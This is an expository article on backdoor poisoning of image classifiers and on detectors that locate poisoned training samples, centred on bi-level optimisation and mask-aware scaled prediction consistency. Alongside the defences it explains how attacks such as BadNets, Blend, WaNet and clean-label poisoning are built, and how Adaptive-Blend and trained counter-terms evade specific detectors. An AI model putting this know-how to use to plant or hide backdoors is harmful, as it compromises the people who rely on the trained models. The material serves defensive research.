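# Detecting poisoned training samples in backdoor attacks by bi-level optimisation

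## Backdoor poisoning and the task of finding the poisoned samples

In a backdoor attack, an attacker tampers with a machine-learning model by altering a small part of its training set. The trained model still handles ordinary inputs as it should, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, the model gives an answer the attacker chose in advance, called the target label. Attackers have this opportunity because few organisations make all their own training data. Most get at least some of it by scraping the web, buying data or downloading public collections, and Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* that the volume makes it impractical to check every sample.

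One response to backdoor poisoning is to search the training set for the altered samples. Some detectors do this by solving two linked optimisation problems, one to fit a description of the trigger and the other to identify the samples that carry it. Most of this work concerns image classifiers.

### An attack on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs, with 50,000 training images split equally among ten classes such as birds, frogs and trucks. In *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled*, Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024) poison it by pasting the same 5-by-5-pixel coloured patch into the bottom right corner of 5,000 training images and changing the labels of those images to a single target class. A network they trained on the whole set classified about 88% of ordinary test images correctly and put 100% of the test images with the patch into the target class.

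The network ends up this way because it has to fit 5,000 images whose labels contradict their content. Those images share the patch, so linking the patch to the label is the easiest way to reduce the training error. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) observed this reliance directly in a subtler attack of their own. When they removed the trigger from the poisoned training images, the network's error on them stayed high throughout training.

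This attack is called BadNets, after *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which demonstrated it on handwritten digits and traffic signs. One backdoored network classified a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign, with 95% confidence. The backdoored digit classifiers had an error rate on clean images at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of an honestly trained one, so a user who tests such a model on clean held-out data will not notice the backdoor.

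Five thousand images is a generous dose. Turner and colleagues reproduced the attack on CIFAR-10 with about 75, or 0.15% of the training set.

### What the attacker and the defender know

Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker who trains the network for the victim and can change anything in the process. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) showed that a much weaker attacker can succeed, one who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data and can only add a few samples. About 50 poisoned samples in a face-recognition training set of some 600,000 images gave an attack success rate above 90%.

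Work on finding poisoned samples mostly assumes that the attacker can tamper only with the training data, though some attacks also assume that the attacker knows the network's architecture or has access to similar data. The victim trains the model and is also the defender. The victim has the full labelled dataset and may train any number of models on it, but does not know the trigger, the target label or how many samples are poisoned.

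Detection methods differ in what else they require. Some need a base set, which is a small collection of samples known to be clean. Others need the poisoning ratio, or a manually set threshold that is effectively a guess at that ratio. Pal and colleagues argue that a realistic method should need neither. Their example is an autism screening tool that learns from home videos sent in by parents, where nobody can supervise the recording. In many other settings, checking a thousand images by hand seems a reasonable requirement, but people can miss poisoning that isn't visible, and several attacks are designed to exploit this.

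### The attacks that detectors have to face

Blend, which also comes from Chen and colleagues, spreads the trigger over the whole picture. Each poisoned image is a weighted average of the original $x$ and a fixed pattern $t$:

$$x' = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\, t$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, a common setting, the pattern is a faint overlay. There is no patch to find.

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) warps the image slightly along a smooth, fixed field of displacements, without adding any content. Human testers took 38.6% of the warped images for genuine ones, against 8.7% of images with a patch. In the original attack, the attacker also controls the training and shows the network randomly warped images with their correct labels. Without this step, the networks learned pixel-level artefacts instead of the warp, and an established defence detected them. Pal and colleagues leave the training untouched,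 so the version of WaNet they test is probably easier to detect than the original.

Clean-label attacks use another way to evade human inspection, which is to keep labels that look right. Simply stamping a patch on images that already belong to the target class hardly works. When Turner and colleagues poisoned a quarter of a class this way, the attack passed 50% success for only one of the ten classes. The network can classify these images by their ordinary features, so it doesn't need to learn the patch. Their label-consistent attack therefore first distorts the images slightly, making them hard for a network to recognise but not for a person, and then adds the trigger. About 300 images are enough. *Narcissus* (2022) describes a clean-label attack that requires only some examples of the target class and poisons 0.05% of the training data or less, which on CIFAR-10 would be at most 25 images.

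Turner and colleagues give poisoning ratios for clean-label attacks as a percentage of the target class, so their 6% is 0.6% of the whole training set.

DFST (deep feature space trojan) changes the style of an entire image. In the version that Pal and colleagues test, a generative network makes the picture look like a sunrise. *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* (2020) adds a process meant to make the backdoor depend on deep features of the network rather than on shallow ones such as a patch of colour. The last of the common test attacks, Adaptive-Blend, was designed to counter a particular group of detectors and can only be understood alongside them.

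### Finding samples, and scoring the search

*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between defences that identify corrupted training samples, defences that flag a corrupted model, and defences that repair a model or train it so that the poison has little effect. These aims are easy to confuse because repair methods often include a rough search for suspicious samples. A rough search can be good enough for repair because unlearning a backdoor may take only a handful of its samples. A full list of the poisoned samples is harder to get but more useful, because whoever has it can delete the samples and retrain, or contact whoever supplied them.

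The simplest way to search for poisoned samples is to look for wrong labels. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images, ran it over a training set with 100 poisoned images among 50,000, and sorted the set by the classifier's error. The 300 images with the highest error included about 20 of the poisoned ones. That is enough to suggest that the set is poisoned, but about 80 poisoned images remain in it. Clean-label attacks provide much less evidence for this search because the poisoned images' labels appear correct.

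The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of poisoned samples that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean samples that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged samples that are poisoned. Most detectors give each sample a score and flag those beyond a threshold, so loosening the threshold to catch more poisoned samples tends to flag more clean ones too. The AUROC, the area under the curve of TPR against FPR, summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned sample gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance.

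Clean samples far outnumber poisoned ones, and this makes good-looking rates misleading. Take the CIFAR-10 example and a detector with a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 10%. It flags all 5,000 poisoned images and also 4,500 of the 45,000 clean ones. Precision is 5,000 out of 9,500, or 53%. In general, with poisoning ratio $\gamma$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\gamma\cdot\text{TPR}}{\gamma\cdot\text{TPR} + (1-\gamma)\cdot\text{FPR}}$$

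If the attacker poisons only 150 images, the same two rates give 150 correct flags and 4,985 false ones, a precision of 3%. The AUROC can be identical in both cases because it does not depend on $\gamma$.

How much the false flags matter depends on how the flags are used. Deleting every flagged image removes a tenth of the clean data, which may be acceptable. But if only 3% of the flagged images are poisoned, the flags are too unreliable for someone who wants to inspect those images or accuse a supplier.

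Missing poisoned images can do more harm than flagging clean ones. If 75 poisoned images are enough for a backdoor, a detector that catches 98.5% of 5,000 still leaves enough for the attack to work. Many papers therefore also retrain the model on the remaining data and measure the attack success rate, the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target label. Turner and colleagues leave out test images that already belong to the target class. Without this exclusion, a perfect classifier with no backdoor would have an attack success rate of 10% on ten equally large classes.

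The imbalance also makes it easier to pick out some clean samples than to pick out the poisoned ones, because a random draw from the example set is already 90% clean. Meta-Sift, which also solves a two-level problem, is designed for this easier task.

### Detectors that look for a second cluster

Before anyone fitted triggers by optimisation, the leading detectors examined the features inside the trained network. These are the list of numbers that the layers before the last compute for each image, and the last layer uses them to predict the class. In a backdoored network, the target class contains both genuine members and images with the trigger, and the features of the two groups tend to form separate clusters. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie et al., 2022) offers two explanations. First, the trigger has to outweigh everything else in the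 image, so the network learns a very strong signal for it. Second, recognising the trigger has little to do with recognising objects, so the network does not need to represent the two alike.

Spectral signatures, a method from 2018, takes the features of all images in a class and finds the direction along which they vary most (the top singular vector of the feature matrix). It scores each image by how far it lies along that direction, then discards the highest scorers, removing 1.5 times the defender's upper estimate of the number of poisoned samples. Activation clustering splits the features of each class into two groups and, if they separate clearly, discards the group that looks poisoned. Two later methods, SCAn and SPECTRE, do the same kind of analysis with better statistics.

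Qi and colleagues built Adaptive-Blend to take the second cloud away. The attacker blends a trigger into a set of images but relabels only half of them. The other half keep their correct labels, so the network can no longer treat the trigger as decisive and has to weigh it against the rest of the picture. The attacker also cuts the trigger into 16 pieces, uses a random half of them in each training image, and blends them in more faintly than usual. At test time the full trigger appears at full strength, which makes up for much of the weakened link. The main experiment on CIFAR-10 used 150 relabelled images, 0.3% of the training set, for each attack. The shares of them that the four detectors removed were:

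| Detector | BadNets | Blend | Adaptive-Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 98.0% | 53.8% | 13.3% |
| Activation clustering | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn | 99.1% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 100% | 96.4% | 6.9% |

Two of the four methods failed even on plain Blend, so a simple attack was enough to beat them at this low poisoning rate. Spectral signatures also discards a quota of images whatever it finds, so it removed 15% of a training set that contained no poison.

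Adaptive-Blend succeeded on 76.5% of triggered test images, compared with 89.0% for plain Blend. It also becomes easier to detect as the number of relabelled images grows, and at around 1,000 the detectors began to work again. The poisoned and clean images are not completely mixed, either. When Qi and colleagues used knowledge of which images were poisoned to draw the best dividing line through the features, some difference between the groups remained. A defender does not have that knowledge, though, so the attack still removed the main reason for relying on clusters. Later methods use other traces that a trigger leaves.

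### The two-level problem

Suppose a defender has some measure of how strongly a sample shows the trigger. The measure depends on what the trigger is, which the defender could work out from the poisoned samples, if only it were clear which samples those are. The bi-level formulation puts this circle into an equation. Give each of the $N$ training samples an indicator $w_i$, equal to 1 if the sample is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and let $\mu$ stand for whatever describes the trigger. Then

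$$\min_{w\in\{0,1\}^N} F\big(w,\mu^*(w)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mu^*(w)=\arg\min_{\mu}\, G(w,\mu)$$

The inner problem, with objective $G$, is to fit $\mu$ to a given split of the data. The outer problem, with objective $F$, is to find the best split, evaluating each one with the $\mu$ fitted to it. In the method of Pal and colleagues, $\mu$ is a mask laid over the image, while in Meta-Sift it is all the weights of a classifier.

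Pal and colleagues start from a version with a single loss $L(x_i,\mu)$, which should come out positive for poisoned samples and negative for clean ones:

$$F=\sum_{i=1}^N (1-w_i)\,L(x_i,\mu),\qquad G=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N w_i\,L(x_i,\mu)$$

The inner problem maximises the loss on the samples currently marked as poisoned, while the outer problem minimises the total loss over the remaining samples. With $\mu$ fixed, the best split marks every sample whose loss is positive.

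But $\mu$ is not fixed. Changing one indicator changes the inner problem, hence $\mu^*$, hence the loss of every other sample, so the indicators cannot be chosen one at a time. Trying every split is infeasible because there are $2^N$ of them, a number with more than 15,000 digits for 50,000 images. Even if exactly 5,000 images were known to be poisoned, the number of possible splits would still have about 7,000 digits. Each split also requires solving an inner problem, which takes many steps of gradient descent and, in some methods, means training a whole network.

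Practical methods therefore approximate the solution. Many first relax the problem by letting the indicators take any value between 0 and 1, so that gradients exist. They then differ in how they handle the dependence of $\mu^*$ on $w$.

*Alternating optimisation* ignores it. The solver holds $\mu$ fixed and updates the split, then holds the split fixed and updates $\mu$, and repeats. For the loss above, one can see what this leaves out by writing the outer objective as

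$$\sum_i L\big(x_i,\mu^*(w)\big)-\sum_i w_i\,L\big(x_i,\mu^*(w)\big)$$

An alternating solver treats the first sum as a constant and optimises only the second. Both of its steps increase $\sum_i w_i L(x_i,\mu)$, so the procedure does not cycle, but it can converge to a bad split. If the first guess marks mostly clean images, $\mu$ may settle on something that clean images have in common, and the next split will then repeat the mistake.

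The other common solvers try to take the dependence into account. Most of them need the hypergradient, the gradient of the outer objective including the way the inner solution shifts with $w$. *Unrolling* gets it by brute force: run a number of gradient steps on the inner problem, keep the whole computation in memory, and differentiate back through it. Memory use grows with the number of steps. *Implicit differentiation* uses the fact that the gradient of $G$ is zero at the inner solution, which gives a formula:

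$$\nabla f(w)=\nabla_w F-\nabla^2_{w\mu}G\,\big[\nabla^2_{\mu\mu}G\big]^{-1}\nabla_\mu F$$

where $f(w)=F(w,\mu^*(w))$. The path by which the solver reached $\mu^*$ no longer matters. The cost has moved into the bracket, a matrix with one row and one column for every entry of $\mu$. That is manageable when $\mu$ is a mask of a few thousand pixels, but for a network with ten million weights nobody can even store the matrix, and solvers approximate its effect instead. Grazzi, Pontil and Salzo (2023), in *Bilevel Optimization with a Lower-level Contraction*, prove that a scheme of this kind converges at close to the best possible rate. Their proof requires an inner problem with a single solution to which the inner steps steadily contract. Training a deep network does not meet that condition, so for detectors that do so the theory is at most a guide.

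*Penalty methods* avoid the hypergradient. They drop the constraint, minimise over $w$ and $\mu$ together, and charge a price $\rho$ for any failure to solve the inner problem:

$$\min_{w,\mu}\;F(w,\mu)+\rho\,\Big[G(w,\mu)-\min_{\nu}G(w,\nu)\Big]$$

The bracket is zero exactly when $\mu$ is an inner solution. If $\rho$ is small, the solver can settle on a $\mu$ that is not an inner solution, while a large $\rho$ makes the problem stiff and slow to solve.

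Attackers got to this mathematics first. Goldblum and colleagues note that one can write data poisoning in general as a bi-level problem, and the roles are then the reverse of the defender's. The attacker's outer variable is the set of poisoned images $X_p$, which must stay close to natural ones. The inner problem is the victim's training run on those images together with the clean ones, $X_c$:

$$\min_{X_p}\;\mathcal L\big(F_{\theta'}(x_t),\,y_{\text{adv}}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta'=\arg\min_{\theta}\,\mathcal L\big(F_\theta(X_p\cup X_c),\,Y\big)$$

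Here $F_\theta$ is the victim's network with weights $\theta$, $Y$ the training labels, $x_t$ an image that the attacker wants misclassified, and $y_{\text{adv}}$ the wrong label intended for it. This formula describes an attack on one chosen image, without a trigger. Early attacks of this type targeted simple models whose training problem has an exact solution. Attacks on neural networks used unrolling, at first for a single-layer network and one poisoned image at a time because unrolling took so much memory. MetaPoison (2020) scaled the approach up to realistic networks and made all its poisoned images together, but it needed many graphics processors.

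## Two signals from the model: predictions that survive scaling, and small masks

The bi-level problem needs a variable $\mu$ that can describe an unknown trigger, and a loss that separates the samples carrying it from the rest. For images, both came from methods that had no outer problem. Here $\mu$ is a mask, an idea taken from attempts to reconstruct a trigger from a trained network. The loss builds on the observation that a backdoored network often keeps assigning the target label to a poisoned image even when the image is made several times brighter.

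### Reconstructing a trigger by gradient descent

A trigger patch works on almost any image. In a backdoored network, then, a small change is enough to move every image into the target class, while moving every image into some other class takes a much larger one. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, search for such small changes directly. They describe a trigger by a pattern $\Delta$, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask $m$, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original image $x$ at each pixel:

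$$x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and mask values run from 0 to 1. BadNets with a 5-by-5 patch uses a mask that is 1 on the patch's 25 pixels and 0 elsewhere. Blend uses a mask that is 0.2 everywhere.

For a suspected target label $y_t$ and a set $X$ of clean images, gradient descent looks for the smallest trigger that works:

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\sum_{x\in X}\ell\big(y_t,f(x')\big)+\lambda\|m\|_1$$

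$f$ is the network and $\ell$ is the usual classification loss, which is low when the network puts $x'$ into class $y_t$. The term $\|m\|_1$ is the sum of the mask values, so it penalises large triggers. Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images still end up in $y_t$. This approach suits images better than text because pixel values are continuous and words are discrete.

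The defender does not know the target label, so they have to run the search once for every label. A label whose mask is far smaller than the median is probably the target. This test worked on all six backdoored networks in the experiments and flagged none of the matching clean networks. But in a face-recognition network with 1,283 labels, it also flagged 23 labels that had no backdoor, and the full search took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor.

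For BadNets attacks, the reconstructed trigger appeared in the right place but was somewhat smaller than the original. On traffic signs, for instance, its mask size was 14.7, compared with 16 for the true patch. Two other networks had been backdoored with the Trojan attack, whose trigger is designed to excite particular neurons. For these, the search returned masks of size 311 and 574, compared with about 3,500 for the original triggers, and the masks were in different parts of the picture from the originals. Gradient descent finds a trigger that works, which may not be the one the attacker used. This is not a serious drawback when testing a network, but it could be when matching the trigger against training images.

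Neural Cleanse tests whether a network has a backdoor and does not separate poisoned training samples from clean ones. In the two-level problem, it fits $\mu=(m,\Delta)$ using clean images that the defender already has. The network classifies an image that already carries the trigger as the target class without any mask, so such an image contributes nothing to the search.

### A separate mask for every image

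Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*, remove the need for a suspected label. Their method, cognitive distillation, takes one image at a time and looks for the smallest part of it that makes the network produce the same output as the whole image:

$$\min_m\;\big\|f(x)-f(x_{cp})\big\|_1+\lambda\|m\|_1+\beta\,TV(m),\qquad x_{cp}=m\odot x+(1-m)\odot\delta$$

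The mask now has the opposite role, so a value of 1 keeps the pixel. The output $f$ is either the network's raw class scores or its deep features. The total variation, $TV$, adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values and so favours smooth masks. A random colour $\delta$, redrawn at every step, fills in the removed pixels. If the filling were always black, the search could remove black pixels without changing the image, including those the network relies on.

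On clean images the masks are large and cover the main object, but on images with a patch trigger they shrink to the patch. Surprisingly, the masks were also small, and scattered, for triggers that cover the whole picture, such as Blend and WaNet. Huang and colleagues checked whether these small regions were enough to plant a backdoor. For eight attacks with full-size triggers, they kept the trigger only where the mask was above 0.05, about 40% of the image, and restored the clean pixels elsewhere. They trained new networks on these images and tested them with the full trigger. The attacks lost little or none of their success, and three of them, including WaNet, became slightly more successful.

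The size of the mask, $\|m\|_1$, is therefore the score, and a small value marks an image as poisoned. Huang and colleagues tested this at a poisoning ratio of 5% on 14 combinations of attack and dataset, each with several network designs. The AUROC on the training sets averaged 0.965. The best of five older detectors averaged 0.846 on CIFAR-10 alone. Style changes were harder to detect, and the method's AUROC against DFST on CIFAR-10 was 0.890.

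A score still needs a threshold. When the defender has some clean images, Huang and colleagues compute the mean and standard deviation of their mask sizes and flag everything below

$$t=\text{mean}-c\cdot\text{standard deviation}$$

where the defender chooses $c$. In their tests on new images they set it to 1. If clean mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 16% of clean images would fall below that line. At a poisoning ratio of 5%, about three in four flagged images would then be clean, even if the detector caught every poisoned one.

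Pal and colleagues class cognitive distillation among the methods that need clean data. The defender needs clean data to set the threshold above, but not to compute the score. Huang and colleagues also suggest comparing each image's score with the mean or median of the whole training set, in which case the defender has to guess how far below it counts as suspicious.

Each mask takes 100 gradient steps, so computing masks for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images takes as many passes through the network as 100 epochs of training. Huang and colleagues trained the networks themselves for only 60 epochs. The method does avoid the circular problem that the bi-level formulation has to solve, because no image's mask depends on a guess about which other images are poisoned. But it also makes no use of the trigger that poisoned images share.

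Small masks can also occur without poisoning. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, Huang and colleagues looked at the images with the smallest masks in a gender classifier. Blond hair and heavy make-up were strongly over-represented among them. The network had learned these features as shortcuts, much as it would learn a trigger, though nobody had planted them. A defender who deletes small-mask images from real data will probably also delete some clean images like these.

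### Predictions that survive brightening

Earlier work had shown that making a trigger brighter does not weaken a backdoor and can even strengthen it. A defender who does not know where the trigger is can brighten the whole image instead. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) did this in *SCALE-UP* and found that a backdoored network's confidence in its original prediction stayed fairly stable for poisoned images but fell for clean ones. In a network without a backdoor, confidence fell for both kinds of image.

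They turned this into a score called scaled prediction consistency (SPC). Let $C(x)$ be the class the network predicts for image $x$, and $\mathcal S$ a set of multipliers. Then

$$\text{SPC}(x)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{n\in\mathcal S}\mathbb 1\{C(n\cdot x)=C(x)\}$$

where $\mathbb 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1, and anything that exceeds 1 after multiplication goes back to 1. Pal and colleagues use the eleven multipliers from 2 to 12.

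Suppose the network classifies a poisoned picture of a frog as a truck, the target label. If the prediction stays "truck" from ×2 to ×10 and changes at ×11 and ×12, nine of eleven predictions agree, so the score is 9/11, or 0.82. A clean frog picture that is still classified as a frog only at ×2 and ×3 scores 2/11, or 0.18. With a threshold of 0.5, the defender flags the first picture and keeps the second.

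The score requires only predicted labels and a dozen queries per image, without gradients or clean data. Guo and colleagues designed it to filter images sent to a deployed model whose internals the defender cannot inspect. On CIFAR-10 test images, its AUROC averaged 0.928 over six attacks. Replacing the brightening with random noise of increasing strength lowered the average to 0.724, so the effect involves more than a general resistance of poisoned images to disturbance. Predictions for some classes survive brightening better than others, but correcting for this with 100 clean images per class raised the average only to 0.933.

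Guo and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain the effect, about a simpler model than a neural network. In their kernel regression, each training image votes for its own label with a weight $K(z,x_i)=e^{-c\|z-x_i\|^2}$ that shrinks with its distance from the image $z$ under examination. Leaving out the few votes from clean members of the target class, the probability of the target label is

$$\phi_t(z)=\frac{\sum_{\text{poisoned}}K(z,x'_i)}{\sum_{\text{clean}}K(z,x_i)+\sum_{\text{poisoned}}K(z,x'_i)}$$

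Now let $z$ be a brightened poisoned image. If the training set has equal numbers of poisoned and clean images, $\phi_t$ is above one half whenever the poisoned images, taken together, are closer to $z$ than the clean images are. The proof shows that the shared trigger makes them closer if the pixel differences between the trigger and clean images, weighted by the trigger's values, average to about zero.

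These assumptions are far from the cases a defender meets. Equal numbers mean a poisoning ratio of 50%, whereas the attacks in the experiments used 5% to 10%, and some attacks need well under 1%. Guo and colleagues argue that a network that overfits its poisoned samples behaves similarly, but the proof does not establish this. The proof also omits the cap of 1 on pixel values and covers only poisoned images. The finding that clean images lose their labels is still based only on experiments.

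The method's dependence on overfitting limits it in practice. Guo and colleagues expect detection to get much worse when the attack succeeds only some of the time. They also found that the method can fail on handwritten digits and traffic signs, perhaps because networks fit these simple datasets so closely that predictions on clean images also stay the same when the images are brightened.

An attacker who knows about SPC can also train against it. Guo and colleagues added a term to the training loss that teaches the network to give brightened poisoned images their correct labels, and the AUROC fell to 0.467. However, mild random noise on the input disabled much of the resulting backdoor. They assumed an attacker who controls training, but the added term is mathematically the same as training on extra labelled images, so someone who can only tamper with the data could probably get a similar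 effect by adding such images.

### Where the scaling signal fails

The SCALE-UP experiments covered six attacks, but not Blend. Pal and colleagues computed SPC on a CIFAR-10 training set poisoned with Blend and got an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance.

The cap on pixel values explains much of this. At ×7, every pixel that started above one seventh of full brightness is at the maximum. A faint overlay consists of small differences between pixels, which disappear once most pixels reach the maximum. Pal and colleagues show a Blend image whose trigger has practically vanished at ×7. If the network assigns such an image to the target class from ×2 to ×6 and to another class afterwards, the score is 5/11, or 0.45, and the image passes as clean. Patches can also disappear when the background brightens until they merge with it.

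Some clean images fail in the opposite direction and get a high score. The network can still recognise a dark object after scaling because the object keeps its structure, with a pixel at 0.05 reaching only 0.6 at ×12. Pal and colleagues found two rarer causes. Some pictures turn completely white, and the network assigns a white image to the same class it had predicted for the original. In another case, a cat disappeared but a yellow patch remained, and the prediction was still "cat". When they pasted the patch onto a black image and a slightly noisy one, the network classified both as cats, but the patch had no such effect on another photograph from the dataset. It was a spurious cue that the network had learned from ordinary data, too weak to matter until brightening removed everything else.

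At a threshold of 0.5, SPC flagged 12.7% of the Blend-poisoned images and 18.3% of the clean ones. With 5,000 poisoned images among 50,000, that is about 635 correct flags and 8,235 false ones. Only 7% of the flagged images would be poisoned, compared with 10% of the whole dataset. For BadNets, SPC detected 57% of the poisoned images, with a false positive rate of 19%. Its AUROC was 0.33 for Adaptive-Blend and 0.35 for DFST, so it usually rated poisoned images as less suspicious than clean ones. Reversing the score would help only a defender who already knew which attack to expect. SPC's average AUROC over all eight attacks on CIFAR-10 was 0.66.

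### Scaling the network instead of the image

*IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) amplifies some of a network's parameters instead of the image's pixels, because pixels have a maximum value and parameters do not. These parameters belong to batch-normalisation layers, which standardise their input features and then apply a learned scale and offset. Multiplying both by 1.5 makes the layer's output 1.5 times as large.

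The procedure starts at the last of these layers and works towards the input, amplifying one more layer each time, until the network misclassifies more than 60% of a small set of clean images. If this happens with $k$ amplified layers, the defender builds five networks, with $k$ to $k+4$ amplified layers. The score of an image is the average probability that these networks assign to the original network's prediction $y'$:

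$$\text{PSC}(x)=\frac15\sum_{i=k}^{k+4}\hat F_i(x)_{y'}$$

An image with a score above 0.9 counts as poisoned. The procedure needs 100 clean images and access to the network's parameters. A defender who trained the network already has the parameters.

The CIFAR-10 AUROCs below come from Guo et al. and Hou et al., who measured them on test images, and from Pal et al., who used training images.

| Attack | Pixel scaling (Guo and colleagues) | Pixel scaling (Pal and colleagues) | Pixel scaling (Hou and colleagues) | Parameter scaling (Hou and colleagues) |
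|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.971 | 0.832 | 0.962 | 1.000 |
| Blend | not tested | 0.503 | 0.644 | 0.998 |
| WaNet | 0.918 | 0.726 | 0.672 | 0.984 |

Two groups independently found that pixel scaling does badly on Blend, and both got much lower figures for WaNet than its inventors did. Parameter scaling averaged about 0.99 over seven attacks. Hou and colleagues also used it to clean training sets. Against three attacks, it found all the poisoned images with a false positive rate close to zero, and networks retrained on the remaining data had attack success rates below 0.5%.

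The method can mistake clean images from the target class for poisoned ones. Hou and colleagues prove that, if features follow a mixture of Gaussian distributions, sufficient amplification pushes any input into the target class. Predictions for clean images from other classes then change, while predictions for poisoned images stay the same because they are already in the target class. Predictions for clean target-class images also stay the same, so by this argument those images should look poisoned too. Under the WaNet attack, the method flagged 69% of clean target-class images, compared with 8% of clean images from other classes. For five of the eight attacks in this comparison, however, it flagged less than 5% of clean target-class images, which the theorem does not explain. Pixel scaling did worse on these images under every attack, flagging between 54% and 94% of them.

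Parameter scaling still needs clean data, since it uses the 100 clean images to choose how many layers to amplify. Pal and colleagues want to do without clean data. They keep the pixel scaling but restrict it to the region of the trigger, using one mask for all the images.

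## Mask-aware scaled prediction consistency: the bi-level problem and its alternating solution

Pal and colleagues first train a network in the ordinary way on the whole suspect dataset, including the poisoned images, and then freeze it. They apply the same mask to every image, hiding or dimming part of it before brightening it. The defender alternates between refitting this mask and deciding again which images count as poisoned. Fitting the mask is a small problem compared with training, because a CIFAR-10 image has only 1,024 pixels to mask, while the network, a ResNet-18, has about 11 million weights.

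### The score

As before, $C(x)$ is the class that the network predicts for image $x$, and $\mathcal S$ is the set of multipliers. The mask $m$ has values from 0, which turns a pixel black, to 1, which keeps it. Before applying the mask, the defender subtracts a small constant $\tau$ from every pixel, so the masked image is $x^m=(x-\tau)\odot m$. The mask-aware score, MSPC, is then

$$\text{MSPC}(x,m,\tau)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{n\in\mathcal S}\phi_n,\qquad \phi_n=\begin{cases}+1&\text{if } C(n\cdot x^m)=C(x)\\-1&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

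With the eleven integer multipliers from 2 to 12, each image has eleven masked and brightened copies. If eight copies get the same prediction as the original image and three get a different one, the score is (8 − 3)/11 = 5/11, which is positive, so the image counts as poisoned. If only five copies get the same prediction, the score is (5 − 6)/11 = −1/11, and the image counts as clean.

The comparison is always with the network's prediction for the original, unmasked image. The target label does not appear in the formula, so the method, unlike Neural Cleanse, does not have to repeat the search for every possible target.

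Subtracting $\tau$ before scaling keeps more of the picture below the maximum pixel value. Without the subtraction, a pixel at 0.15 reaches the maximum at ×7. With $\tau=0.1$, the value that Pal and colleagues use, the same pixel drops to 0.05 and reaches only 0.6 at ×12. The subtraction also turns any pixel darker than 0.1 black.

Intermediate mask values have a similar but stronger effect. Where the mask is 1/12, multiplying by 12 only restores the pixel's shifted brightness, so it never reaches the maximum. The eleven copies then show that part of the picture at between one sixth of its shifted brightness and all of it. A faint overlay such as Blend can survive this. Low mask values seem to be common in practice, since Pal and colleagues threshold their pictures of learned masks at 0.08 or 0.008, and at 0.001 in one case with WaNet.

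Now take the mask away. With $m=1$ everywhere, $\tau=0$ and $a$ agreements among the $|\mathcal S|$ copies,

$$\text{MSPC}=\frac{a-(|\mathcal S|-a)}{|\mathcal S|}=\frac{2a}{|\mathcal S|}-1=2\,\text{SPC}-1$$

A positive MSPC is therefore equivalent to an SPC above 0.5. Guo and colleagues left the SPC threshold to the defender. The method of Pal and colleagues also has a detection threshold, a majority vote among the multipliers, although they present the method as threshold-free. Their threshold does not need to be adjusted to the attack or the poisoning ratio, which is what matters to a defender who knows neither.

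The choice of multipliers still affects how strict the vote is. The clean frog picture from the SPC example, whose predicted class stays the same only at ×2 and ×3, scores −7/11 over the multipliers 2 to 12. With only 2, 3 and 4, it would score +1/3 and count as poisoned.

### The outer and the inner problem

The outer problem is to choose the indicators $w_i$ (again 1 for poisoned and 0 for clean) so that the images left as clean have the lowest possible total score:

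$$\min_{w\in\{0,1\}^N}\;\sum_{i=1}^N(1-w_i)\,\text{MSPC}\big(x_i,m^*(w),\tau\big)$$

The inner problem supplies the mask $m^*(w)$. Writing $p(x)$ for the class probabilities that the network gives for image $x$, it is

$$m^*(w)=\arg\min_m\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N w_i\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{n\in\mathcal S}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x_i)\,\big\|\,p(n\cdot x_i^m)\big)+\lambda\|m\|_1$$

The sum includes only images currently marked as poisoned. For these, the mask should keep the network's output as close as possible to its output on the original image, at every multiplier. The last term penalises large masks, as in Neural Cleanse and cognitive distillation.

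The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two sets of probabilities,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\|q)=\sum_c p_c\ln\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

The divergence is zero when the two predictions are identical. If the network is certain of one class for the original image, the divergence reduces to $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability of that class for the masked copy. It is 0.11 when $q$ is 0.9 and 0.69 when $q$ is 0.5.

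Gradient descent cannot fit the mask to MSPC directly. A tiny change to one mask value nearly always leaves the predicted class unchanged, so MSPC stays constant and its gradient is zero. Occasionally a prediction flips and the score jumps, and the gradient is undefined at that point. The predicted probabilities do change smoothly with the mask, and Pal and colleagues argue that for a poisoned image they should stay similar across multipliers, just as the predicted class does.

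The KL divergence could not replace MSPC in the outer problem, though. The counting score has a natural point for dividing the images, at zero. The KL divergence is never negative, so it has no such point, and the defender would again have to choose a threshold.

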